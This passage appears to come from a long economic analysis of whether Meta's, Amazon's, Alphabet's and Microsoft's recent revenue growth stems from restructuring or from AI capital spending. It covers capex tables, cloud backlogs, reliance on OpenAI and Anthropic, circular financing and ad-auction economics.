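A better argument for restructuring than the margin figures is that the cuts freed money and people for AI, so AI revenue is partly a result of restructuring. Meta's plans support this. In early 2024 it expected hiring to shift its workforce towards "higher-cost technical roles", and a year later its hiring priorities included infrastructure, generative AI and monetization (earning more from its products). In spring 2026 it cut 10% of its workforce and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes the layoffs as a way to offset AI investment and the transfers as a possible move into AI roles. Meta is also taking money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, to fund AI (Gerut, *Meta’s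 revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

The financial part of the argument is weak because layoffs save too little compared with planned capex. Suppose each job costs $500,000 a year, including shares. Meta's 8,000 job cuts in 2026 would then save $4 billion a year, about 3% of its planned capex of $135 billion to $145 billion. At the same cost per job, which is probably too high for Amazon, cutting 30,000 jobs would save Amazon $15 billion a year. *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months* (Ziyauddin, 2026) reports that the company planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, so the savings would equal 7.5% of that investment.

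Meta was not short of money when it made its earlier cuts either. It spent $49.8 billion buying back shares in 2023 and 2024, money it could have spent on servers without laying anyone off. Cash is tighter now, with free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion in Q3 2026, so savings matter more, even if they pay for only a small part of the construction.

The effect of staffing changes is harder to judge. Moving a good engineer to a better project could be worth far more than their salary. Yet Meta's revenue growth was highest before the 2026 layoffs, at 33% in Q1 (Meta (2026)). It fell to 28% in Q2, when Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance (Meta (2026)), and to 26% in Q3. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), most of the people Meta cut in May were still included in its headcount of 75,472 at the end of June, so any benefit had little time to appear.

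Margins did not rise either. Meta's operating margin fell from 40% in Q3 2025 to 20% in Q3 2026. It would still have fallen, to 35%, without a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health ($22.88 billion ÷ $64.60 billion, from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Costs excluding that charge rose 36%, faster than revenue.

Meta had planned to go much further. Internal documents seen by Reuters described Project OT, a plan to shrink parts of the workforce by up to 60% and give much of the remaining work to AI agents (*Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI*, The News International, 2026). Meta cancelled the second wave of layoffs when the agents performed worse than it had hoped, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). By June, Zuckerberg had admitted mistakes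 in the restructuring, and Meta had ruled out more company-wide layoffs that year (*Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring*, Ziyauddin, 2026).

When a business receives staff and servers together, company totals don't show whether restructuring or AI spending raised its sales. Businesses that received only one of them would provide better evidence. Higher sales in teams that gained engineers but no new computing capacity would be evidence for restructuring, while sales that rose whenever capacity opened, even in teams that had not been reorganised, would be evidence for AI spending. This comparison requires the dates of the staff transfers and server deliveries, which only the companies have.

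Outsiders can test the restructuring explanation by following Amazon's stores division, which lost office jobs in October 2026 and depends far less on new AI capacity than AWS does. The case for restructuring would be stronger if the division's margins kept rising through 2027 and its sales growth then moved clearly above 11%, without a similar pickup at other online retailers.

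## The case for AI spending in cloud computing

AI spending is the best explanation for the faster growth of cloud computing since late 2025. The cloud companies could not have met the demand for AI without the new data centres, although the data centres did not create that demand. It is less clear how long the demand will last, because two AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), account for a large part of the contracts signed so far.

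### Capital spending from 2019 to 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect capex of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about ten times as much as in 2019.

| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 69.9 | – |
| 2020 | 22.3 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 20.6 | 93.6 | +34% |
| 2021 | 24.6 | 55.4 | 19.2 | 27.5 | 126.7 | +35% |
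| 2022 | 31.5 | 58.3 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 150.2 | +19% |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 48.1 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 149.7 | 0% |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 77.7 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 245.0 | +64% |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 128.3 | 72.2 | 118.0 | 409.9 | +67% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 | +76% to +81% |

*Billions of dollars in calendar years. Meta's and Microsoft's figures include finance leases. Most figures before 2025 are provisional, as is Microsoft's for 2025.*

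*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' own forecasts and puts the four companies' combined capex in Q3 2026 at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion of that (including finance leases), Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Alphabet no longer pays for all of its building from its own earnings. According to Gerut, it raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June 2026 to help fund the building.

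The table shows two separate spending booms. Amazon accounted for three-quarters of the increase between 2019 and 2021, when it was expanding its delivery network as well as its data centres. Total spending was flat in 2023, the year the companies' revenue growth recovered, and the AI boom began only in 2024.

Some of this spending still goes to businesses other than cloud computing. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's capex in Q3 2026. Meta's servers mostly support its own products, so the comparisons with cloud growth below leave Meta out.

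### From a signed contract to revenue

| Step | Usual delay | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A customer signs a contract | – | Backlog rises |
| The cloud company finds a site and a power supply | One to five years | Little capex |
| Builders put up the data centre | One to two years | Capex rises, but not yet depreciation |
| Suppliers deliver the servers | Six months to a year after the order | Capex rises again |
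| Engineers install and test them | One to three months | Depreciation starts |
| The customer uses them | Several years | Revenue rises and backlog falls |

*The delays are provisional and vary widely.*

These steps overlap, and a company can skip the slowest ones by putting new servers into a building it already owns or rents. Alphabet's finance chief, quoted by Fitzgerald, said that about 65% of the company's infrastructure spending in Q3 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Most of that money could therefore produce revenue within months, while the rest may take years. Meta, for example, has already committed money to data centres in Texas and Louisiana but will not begin renting them until 2028 and 2029 respectively.

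Google Cloud's backlog was $561 billion at the end of Q3 2026. 黃 (2026) reports in *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* that Alphabet expects slightly more than 55% of it to become revenue within 24 months. That is about $309 billion, compared with $246 billion if Google Cloud repeated its Q3 revenue for eight quarters. Google Cloud could therefore keep growing for a while without new contracts, if it can open the capacity and its customers can pay.

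### Whether growth followed capacity

| Quarter | Capex of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft ($ billion) | AWS growth | Azure growth | Google Cloud growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 30 | 37% | 46% | 44% |
| Q2 2022 | 30 | 33% | 40% | 36% |
| Q3 2022 | 29 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Q4 2022 | 30 | 20% | 31% | 32% |
| Q1 2023 | 27 | 16% | 27% | 28% |
| Q2 2023 | 28 | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| Q3 2023 | 31 | 12% | 29% | 22% |
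| Q4 2023 | 36 | 13% | 30% | 26% |
| Q1 2024 | 40 | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Q2 2024 | 49 | 19% | 29% | 29% |
| Q3 2024 | 54 | 19% | 33% | 35% |
| Q4 2024 | 63 | 19% | 31% | 30% |
| Q1 2025 | 63 | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Q2 2025 | 78 | 17% | 39% | 32% |
| Q3 2025 | 93 | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Q4 2025 | 104 | 24% | 39% | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 112 | 28% | 40% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 141 | – | – | 82% |
| Q3 2026 | 175 | 39% | 48% | 103% |

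*Most figures before 2026 are provisional. Amazon's capex includes finance leases from Q2 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.*

The growth rates for Q1 2026 come from ITPro's *Big tech earnings*, and the 34% figure for Google Cloud in Q3 2025 comes from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

Quarterly capex tripled between Q3 2023 and Q3 2025, but cloud growth rose only moderately, and much of the rise at AWS came because customers had finished cutting their cloud bills. Growth at AWS and Google Cloud began to accelerate sharply in Q4 2025, about two years after capex began its rapid rise. By then AWS had added 3.8 gigawatts of power in 12 months, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025), so new capacity came before faster growth. But a sudden jump in demand for AI in late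 2025 would have produced the same timing.

The next table compares the dollar increase in the three clouds' revenue with capex in the previous year and in the same year, which gives some idea of the delay.

| Year to | Rise in annual rate of cloud revenue | Capex in the previous year | Capex in the same year | Rise per dollar of previous year's capex | Rise per dollar of same year's capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
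| Q3 2023 | 27 | 118 | 116 | $0.23 | $0.24 |
| Q3 2024 | 45 | 116 | 179 | $0.39 | $0.25 |
| Q3 2025 | 63 | 179 | 297 | $0.35 | $0.21 |
| Q3 2026 | 157 | 297 | 532 | $0.53 | $0.30 |

*Billions of dollars, except the last two columns. The rise in annual rate is the year's increase in quarterly revenue, multiplied by four. Mostly provisional.*

The amount brought in by each dollar of the previous year's capex more than doubled. It would have stayed about the same if capex produced revenue after exactly one year. Revenue matches the same year's capex better, which suggests a delay of months for much of the spending. That is plausible when most of the money buys servers, but the same pattern would appear if fast-growing sales were causing the capex.

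Comparing the companies has the same problem. In the year to Q3 2026, Alphabet's capex rose 114%, AWS's 102% and Microsoft's 30%. The companies rank in the same order by the change in their cloud growth rates, which rose by 69 percentage points at Google Cloud, 19 at AWS and eight at Azure. But the year before, Alphabet's capex rose 83%, according to Constellation Research, while Google Cloud's growth rate slipped from 35% to 34%. Three companies are far too few to separate cause from effect.

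Google Cloud's backlog rose from $155 billion in Q3 2025 to $460 billion in Q1 2026. Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast from $175–185 billion in January to $180–190 billion in April and $195–205 billion in July. Customers were signing very large contracts before Alphabet decided to build more, so demand was driving the capex, at least in part.

The capex is still relevant. Harbour's customer also signed before Harbour bought the server, but Harbour would have had nothing to rent out without it. The cloud companies needed the capex to grow if they could not have served their new customers with the machines they already had, and there is strong evidence of a shortage.

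Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that limited capacity had kept Google Cloud from growing faster. In October the company was still trying to add capacity, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Executives often tell investors that demand exceeds supply, so their actions are better evidence. Alphabet plans to rent more computing from outside companies in Q4 2026, even though it expects this to reduce its cloud margin. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

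Profit margins also suggest that the new capacity filled up, since idle servers would have lowered them. In the year to Q3 2026, Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%, and AWS's rose from 35% (operating income of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion) to 39%, based on Amazon's figures.

A better test would use changes in capacity that are unrelated to demand. Microsoft's late deliveries are the closest example. If Azure's growth slows during the delays and picks up when the deliveries arrive, while customers' orders stay the same, that would be good evidence that capacity determines how fast Azure grows.

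### AI's share of Azure's growth

From 2023 until early 2025, Microsoft told investors how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI services.

| Quarter | Azure growth in constant currency | Points from AI | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 28% | 3 | 25 |
| Q4 2023 | 28% | 6 | 22 |
| Q1 2024 | 31% | 7 | 24 |
| Q2 2024 | 30% | 8 | 22 |
| Q3 2024 | 34% | 12 | 22 |
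| Q4 2024 | 31% | 13 | 18 |
| Q1 2025 | 35% | 16 | 19 |

*All figures are provisional.*

On these figures, AI accounted for the whole rise in Azure's growth rate from 28% to 35%, while everything else contributed 19 percentage points, down from 25.

Part of that fall came from the other services' shrinking share of Azure. AI made up about 5% of Azure in Q1 2024 (7 ÷ 131), so the other services were 95% of the starting revenue and grew about 20% over the next year (19 ÷ 0.95). They had grown about 25% in Q3 2023, so their growth did slow. The slowdown may have been larger than it looks, because the narrower definition of Azure that Microsoft adopted in 2024 left out some slower-growing products.

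This is hard to reconcile with the cyclical explanation, because customers were finishing their cost cuts during these quarters, which should have made ordinary cloud services grow faster. But a shortage of data center capacity may explain why they didn't. If Microsoft gave AI customers power and floor space that other customers wanted, AI would have slowed growth in the rest of Azure while adding to the total.

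Microsoft's later figures allow only a rough update. According to ITPro, its AI business had an annual run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) of $37 billion in Q1 2026, up 123%. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, up from $4.1 billion a year earlier. The increase of about $5.1 billion equals 40% of the $12.6 billion growth in Microsoft's total revenue.

Azure's revenue was about $19 billion in Q1 2025 (a provisional figure). If all of Microsoft's AI revenue belonged to Azure, AI would have contributed 27 percentage points of Azure's 40% growth in Q1 2026 (5.1 ÷ 19). AI's actual contribution is lower, because the AI business also includes the Copilot assistants in Microsoft's office software. Ordinary services therefore contributed at least 13 points.

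### Sales of ordinary services to AI customers

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that such calculations understate AI's effect. Fitzgerald quotes him describing "a strong linkage between AI spend and growth in our revenue for core services" (ordinary computing, storage and networking).

Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, has described how AI projects could lead customers to buy other cloud services. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, needs computing power to act, storage for its memory and a database to look things up in (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A customer who pays $100 for an AI model might then pay another $30 for these services. The cloud company would count only the $100 as AI revenue, although the AI project caused all $130 of spending.

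Buying AI services could plausibly lead customers to spend more on ordinary cloud services, but a link between the two does not prove it. A fast-growing company tends to buy more of everything, so its AI spending and storage bills can rise together even if neither causes the other. Amazon could test for this effect by measuring how customers' ordinary cloud bills change after their first large AI purchase, then comparing that with the change over the same period for similar customers that bought no AI.

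Microsoft's figures are a weaker check on Jassy's claim. Between Q3 2023 and Q1 2025, AI's contribution to Azure's growth rose fivefold while growth in the rest of Azure slowed, so any extra sales of ordinary services were too small to prevent the slowdown. The claim could still be true of 2026, because businesses now use far more agents than they did in that period.

### Chips sold as hardware

Some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling hardware rather than renting out capacity. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which for years customers could only rent in Google's data centres. Google now also sells complete TPU systems for customers to run in their own buildings. It first included these sales in cloud revenue in Q2 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

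Google called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth in Q3 2026 but has not published the amount. Kurian said that growth without them was "very, very strong".

An August estimate by Morgan Stanley, reported by IEEE ComSoc, narrows the range. The bank expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts, for $84 billion, in 2027. At the 2027 price of about $26 billion per gigawatt, the 0.3 gigawatts would sell for about $8 billion. Alphabet expects more of these sales in Q4 than in Q3, so Q3 probably had no more than half.

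| Assumed hardware sales in Q3 2026 | Google Cloud's growth without them | Hardware's share of the $15.6 billion increase |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 89% | 13% |
| $4 billion | 76% | 26% |
| $8 billion (the full half-year estimate) | 50% | 51% |

*With $4 billion of sales, for example, growth without hardware is (30.7 − 4) ÷ 15.2 − 1.*

Even in the very unlikely case in the last row, Google Cloud grew faster than the 34% of a year earlier, so hardware alone does not explain the boom. But hardware may explain why growth rose from 82% in Q2 to 103% in Q3, since growth without it was probably between 76% and 89%. Subtracting $4 billion also lowers the combined growth of the three clouds from 56% to 50%.

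Harbour's rented server brings in revenue for six years, whereas a hardware seller has to find new buyers every year. If Harbour instead resold the $60,000 server for $80,000, its revenue would jump by 80% in the first year, then fall back to its old level in the second unless it found another buyer.

These sales also provide little evidence of whether capex pays off, because most of their cost is never recorded as capex. Google buys the components, holds them as inventory and delivers them. 网易 reports that all of this inventory is for contracts customers have already signed, which reduces the risk of unsold stock. If Morgan Stanley is right about 2027, hardware alone will bring in more that year than all of Google Cloud did in 2025 ($58.7 billion), and Google Cloud's headline growth will become a poor measure of its rental business.

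### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

When the cloud companies published their Q1 2026 results, The Information suggested that much of the demand was probably coming from the largest AI developers. Jassy had also said that the AI labs were "spending an incredible amount of money on compute" (computing power), but that ordinary businesses were buying AI too.

This dependence is clearest in the cloud companies' backlogs. Anthropic has committed to pay the three companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

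| | Backlog, Q3 2025 | Backlog, Q3 2026 | Anthropic's minimum commitment | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 155 | 561 | 121.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 392 | 677 | 44.9 | 281* |
| AWS | 200 | – | 110.0 | 138* |

*Billions of dollars. An asterisk marks a provisional figure from the end of 2025 or early 2026; a dash marks a missing one. Commitments may not match the amounts counted in backlog exactly.*

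Anthropic's commitment equals 22% of Google Cloud's backlog and 7% of Microsoft's. OpenAI made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025 (a provisional figure). If that amount has not changed, OpenAI's share is now about 42%, and the two developers together account for nearly half of what Microsoft's business customers have promised to buy. At AWS, the two developers' commitments together exceed the entire backlog of a year earlier.

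Alphabet has other ties to its customers. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises covering other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant of one of these data centres stopped paying, Alphabet could have to pay the rent itself, and it might also lose that tenant as a customer.

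Anthropic accounts for a much smaller share of the three clouds' current revenue. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 55% of that, about $9.0 billion, on computing and infrastructure (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The clouds' combined revenue in those six months was roughly $180 billion, including estimates for missing AWS and Azure figures. Even if they had received the whole $9.0 billion, Anthropic would have supplied only about 5% of their revenue and at most a sixth of their growth over the year.

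OpenAI's payments are harder to estimate. If it spent twice as much as Anthropic, the two together would account for about 15% of the clouds' revenue. AWS also sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to other businesses, so it depends on them for more than their own payments. Still, the two developers matter far more to the growth the cloud companies have promised than to the growth they have already reported.

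### Circular financing in one contract

In **circular financing**, a supplier invests in a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. Telephone-equipment makers did something similar in the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic, which Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes in detail, show how it works:

1. Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024. Amazon records this money as an investment, so it affects neither capex nor revenue.
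2. Anthropic made AWS its main cloud supplier and agreed to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
3. Anthropic pays AWS for computing, and Amazon counts the payments as revenue.
4. Other investors buy shares in Anthropic at a higher price, which makes Amazon's stake worth more. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of such gains in Q3 2025. They raised its net income but not its revenue or operating profit.
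5. The higher price makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money, and it spends some of that on more computing.

Grogan argues that having a supplier as an investor removes a normal restraint on a young company's spending. Investors usually press such a company to keep its costs down, but a supplier gains when those costs rise.

How much this matters depends on where the customer's money comes from. Suppose a start-up pays Harbour $20,000 to rent a server for a year.

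| Source of the start-up's money | Amount | What it means for Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's own customers | $9,000 | Somebody wants the finished product, so the payments can continue |
| Outside investors | $6,000 | The money is new to Harbour, but it stops if the investors lose confidence |
| Harbour's investment in the start-up | $5,000 | Harbour is getting its own money back |

Harbour reports $20,000 of revenue, but only $15,000 of it is new money, and only $9,000 comes from people who use the start-up's product.

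Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic equals 7% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon. Another $25 billion of investment would raise that to 30% (33 ÷ 110). Most of the money for the contract therefore has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors, including Google.

### The AI developers' own revenue

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have paid at least half of the bill. Critics of circular financing had a strong case then. A year later, revenue from customers had risen sharply to $16.3 billion, and computing and infrastructure cost $9.0 billion, or 55% of that. This left $7.3 billion towards staff and other costs.

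This is a good reply to the claim that the cloud boom is only the cloud companies' own money coming back to them. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that the arrangement was collapsing, but Anthropic's sales in the same half-year are hard to reconcile with that. Nobody can trace individual dollars through a company's bank account, and some of Anthropic's customers may also depend on investors' money. But $16.3 billion is about twice what Amazon had invested under the two deals Grogan describes.

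The reply applies better to the computing Anthropic has already used than to the computing it has promised to buy. Its infrastructure commitments total $895.4 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Of that, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled, which leaves $681.6 billion that does not and cannot. Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

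At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have revenue of $32.6 billion a year. Its minimum payments to the three cloud companies alone total $276.2 billion, about eight and a half times that amount. If computing stayed at 55% of revenue and all of it came from these three suppliers, Anthropic would need about $500 billion of revenue over the life of the contracts to cover the payments (276.2 ÷ 0.55). It could reach that total in a few years if its revenue keeps multiplying. If revenue levels off, the cloud companies will find out only after they have built much of the capacity.

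## The case for AI spending in advertising

AI has probably raised Meta's advertising revenue since 2022, but the public evidence is too weak to show by how much. AI's effect is harder to isolate at Meta than at cloud companies, which sell computing capacity directly, because advertisers pay Meta for attention and sales, and these depend on many things besides AI. Google's AI answers seem to be slowing the growth of its search advertising.

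### How an advertising auction works

Each time someone opens Instagram or searches on Google, the platform auctions the ad spaces on the screen. An advertiser usually states how much it will pay for a result, such as a sale, and the platform predicts how likely this person is to buy. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of showing the ad. The ad with the highest expected value wins, and in the simplest kind of auction the advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up. (Real auctions also reward ads that people like, and payment rules vary.)

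Suppose two shoe shops bid $20 and $18 per sale, and two tent shops bid $30 and $27. Ana has a 1.8% chance of buying shoes if she sees a shoe ad, and a 0.2% chance of buying a tent if she sees a tent ad. Ben's chances are 0.2% for shoes and 1.0% for a tent. A crude model gives both people the same average chances, 1.0% for shoes and 0.6% for a tent.

| Model and viewer | Winner | Winner's expected value | Price paid |
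|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model, Ana | First shoe shop | 20 cents | 18 cents |
| Crude model, Ben | First shoe shop | 20 cents | 18 cents |
| Better model, Ana | First shoe shop | 36 cents | 32.4 cents |
| Better model, Ben | First tent shop | 30 cents | 27 cents |

The platform still shows two ads, but its revenue rises by 65%, from 36 cents to 59.4 cents. Better targeting raises prices here only because similar shops compete for the same person. With only one shop of each kind, the better model would cut revenue to 10 cents, because no rival shoe shop would bid for Ana and no rival tent shop would bid for Ben. This risk is smaller for Meta and Google, which have millions of advertisers.

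AI can also increase the number of ad spaces and advertisers. Better recommendations keep people watching longer, which gives the platform more spaces to sell. Better ad copy and images turn more viewers into buyers, so advertisers can afford higher bids. Automated production lets a small business that can't afford a studio make dozens of ads. AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* describes how AI Max, a Google tool, bids on search terms that the advertiser would not otherwise have chosen. Many searches show no ads because they seem to have no commercial value, and Google is using AI to place ads on some of them.

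Better results for advertisers raise the platform's revenue only if they lead existing advertisers to spend more or attract new ones. A shop that spends $1,000 a month whatever happens gets more sales for its money, but the platform earns no more from it.

### Volume and price at Meta

Advertising revenue is the number of **impressions** (individual showings of an ad) multiplied by the average price per impression. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta's impressions rose 10% and its average price rose 14% in Q3 2026, which together imply revenue growth of 25.4% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). Actual advertising revenue rose 25.9%, from $50.08 billion to $63.06 billion, and rounding explains the difference.

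| Period | Impressions | Average price | The two combined | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +10% | +24% | +36% | +37% |
| 2022 | +18% | −16% | −1% | −1% |
| 2023 | +28% | −9% | +16% | +16% |
| 2024 | +11% | +10% | +22% | +22% |
| 2025 | +12% | +9% | +22% | +22% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +25% | +26% |

*Figures for 2021 to 2025 are provisional.*

Meta's growth in 2023 came entirely from showing more ads, as the average price per ad fell. Price has contributed far more since then. In Q3 2025 ad impressions rose 14% and the average price rose 10% (both figures are provisional). Meta was growing at the same rate as a year earlier, when the contributions of impressions and price were roughly reversed.

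Neither number measures the effect of AI alone. Meta's apps had 2.8% more daily users in September 2026 than a year earlier (3.64 billion against 3.54 billion, according to Xinhua), so the number of ads per user rose about 7% (1.10 ÷ 1.028). AI recommendations may have kept people on the apps for longer, but showing ads more often would also raise the number of ads per user.

Price is even harder to interpret. It rises when targeting improves, but also when advertisers have more money, the dollar weakens, or more of the impressions are in rich countries, where ads cost more. On the partner websites and apps where Google places ads, the average price per impression also rose 14% in Q3 2026. But Rijo reports that impressions there fell 14%, and *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that revenue rose only 1.4%. Google's ads in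 apps were growing while its ads on websites were shrinking, so some of the price rise may come only from the change in the mix of ads.

Meta credits AI with improving engagement and advertising, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not specify how much of the revenue increase came from AI.

### The slump of 2022

Meta's advertising shrank in 2022 partly because the whole market weakened. Google Search makes a useful comparison, because a search reveals what someone wants and its ads depend less on tracking people. Search revenue growth fell from 36% in Q4 2021 to −2% a year later. Meta's advertising growth fell from 20% to −4%. The strong dollar hurt both, and reduced Meta's 2022 revenue by about $6 billion. (All figures in this paragraph are provisional.)

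Over the full year, however, Meta's advertising revenue fell 1% while Google Search revenue grew 9%. That ten-point gap equals about $12 billion of Meta's 2021 advertising revenue, which was $114.9 billion (also provisional).

Apple's limits on tracking probably explain much of the gap. From April 2021, iPhone apps had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Until then, Meta had learned from shops' websites which Meta users later bought something, and had used those sales to improve its predictions. It lost much of this information for people who refused, so its predictions became more like those of the crude model in the auction example.

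In February 2022 Meta's finance chief provisionally estimated that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or 8% of its 2021 revenue. The estimate was relative to a world without the change, and some of the loss had already occurred in 2021, so the 2022 growth rate reflects less than the full $10 billion.

Short videos added to Meta's problems. The company was promoting Reels, its competitor to TikTok, but an hour of Reels earned less than an hour of the older feeds it replaced. In October 2022 Meta estimated the cost at more than $500 million a quarter (provisional). TikTok was also taking viewers and advertisers from Meta, which had no comparable estimate of that loss.

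*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim that the tracking data mattered. It compared Meta campaigns that sought sales, and so needed tracking, with campaigns that sought only clicks. After Apple's change, the click rate of the first group fell about 37% relative to the second. The revenue of online shops that relied heavily on Meta fell by more than a third relative to shops that did not.

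Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, used a randomised experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta showed some users ads chosen without data from outside its own apps. The median cost of winning one extra customer rose from $43.88 to $60.19, or 37%. The team included Meta employees, and the experiment removed the outside data altogether, whereas Apple's change affected only iPhone users who refused. (The details of both studies are provisional.)

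Both studies show that the quality of Meta's predictions had a large effect on what its ads were worth to advertisers, so better AI could plausibly recover some of that value. Neither study measures Meta's own revenue loss.

### Whether the recovery followed the spending

Meta's revenue growth rose from −4% in Q4 2022 to 25% in Q4 2023, while its annual capex fell from $32.0 billion in 2022 to $28.1 billion in 2023. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if new spending raised revenue in the same year.

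The reply is that Meta had already bought the hardware. Its capex rose 67% in 2022 (32.0 ÷ 19.2), and Mark Zuckerberg later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips that year because it lacked the computing power to recommend Reels well. In early 2023 Zuckerberg said that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since Reels launched. By the autumn Reels was no longer reducing total revenue. (These statements are provisional.)

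I find this reply convincing for part of the recovery. It fits the 28% rise in impressions in 2023, because better recommendations should create more ad spaces before advertisers bid more for them. A delay of about a year is also reasonable, since engineers have to install the servers and retrain the models. But if the delay is flexible, one can credit almost any recovery to some earlier purchase. The market was also recovering in 2023, and Meta was growing from a weak base.

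The link is no clearer in 2026. Meta's capex in Q3 was 80% higher than a year earlier ($34.9 billion against $19.4 billion, in Gerut's figures), but revenue grew 26% in both quarters. Total capex is a poor measure of Meta's spending on AI for advertising, because much of the new hardware has little to do with ads. Meta is also training large AI models and running Muse, an AI agent for which it has given no revenue figure.

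### Chinese exporters

Another cause of the 2023 recovery was a surge of advertising by Chinese companies selling abroad, led by the shopping apps Temu and Shein. Meta's revenue from advertisers based in China rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $13.7 billion in 2023 (both provisional). This $6.3 billion increase was 34% of Meta's total revenue increase of $18.3 billion. Without it, Meta's revenue would have grown 10% in 2023 instead of 16%.

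This subtraction overstates Meta's loss in one way and understates it in another. If Temu had not bid, Meta would have sold most of the same ad spaces to the runners-up for somewhat less, so it would not have lost the whole $6.3 billion. But Temu's bids also raised the prices that other advertisers paid, which the subtraction ignores.

Chinese ad spending and AI are partly connected causes, because an exporter has more reason to advertise if Meta can find its buyers. But Temu's owner was spending heavily to win customers in new countries and would probably have bought many ads even without better targeting.

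Advertising by Chinese exporters accounts for less of Meta's later growth. Revenue from China rose by another $4.7 billion in 2024, contributing 3.5 of that year's 22 percentage points of growth. In May 2025, the United States ended duty-free treatment for small parcels from China, and some exporters cut their American advertising. Meta still grew 22% in the quarter that included the change and 26% in the next. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that online commerce again led Meta's advertising growth in Q3 2026, but that category includes shops everywhere, not only Chinese exporters. The figures and events in this paragraph are provisional.

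### What the experiments measured

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of the advertising market, because both groups face the same economy. However, these experiments rarely measure revenue.

The best evidence on how feed ranking affects time spent comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023). In a 2020 experiment with Meta, the researchers randomly gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Those users spent roughly 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram, which shows that the usual ranking keeps people on the apps longer. But the experiment replaced that ranking entirely, so it does not measure the gain from running a larger model on newer chips.

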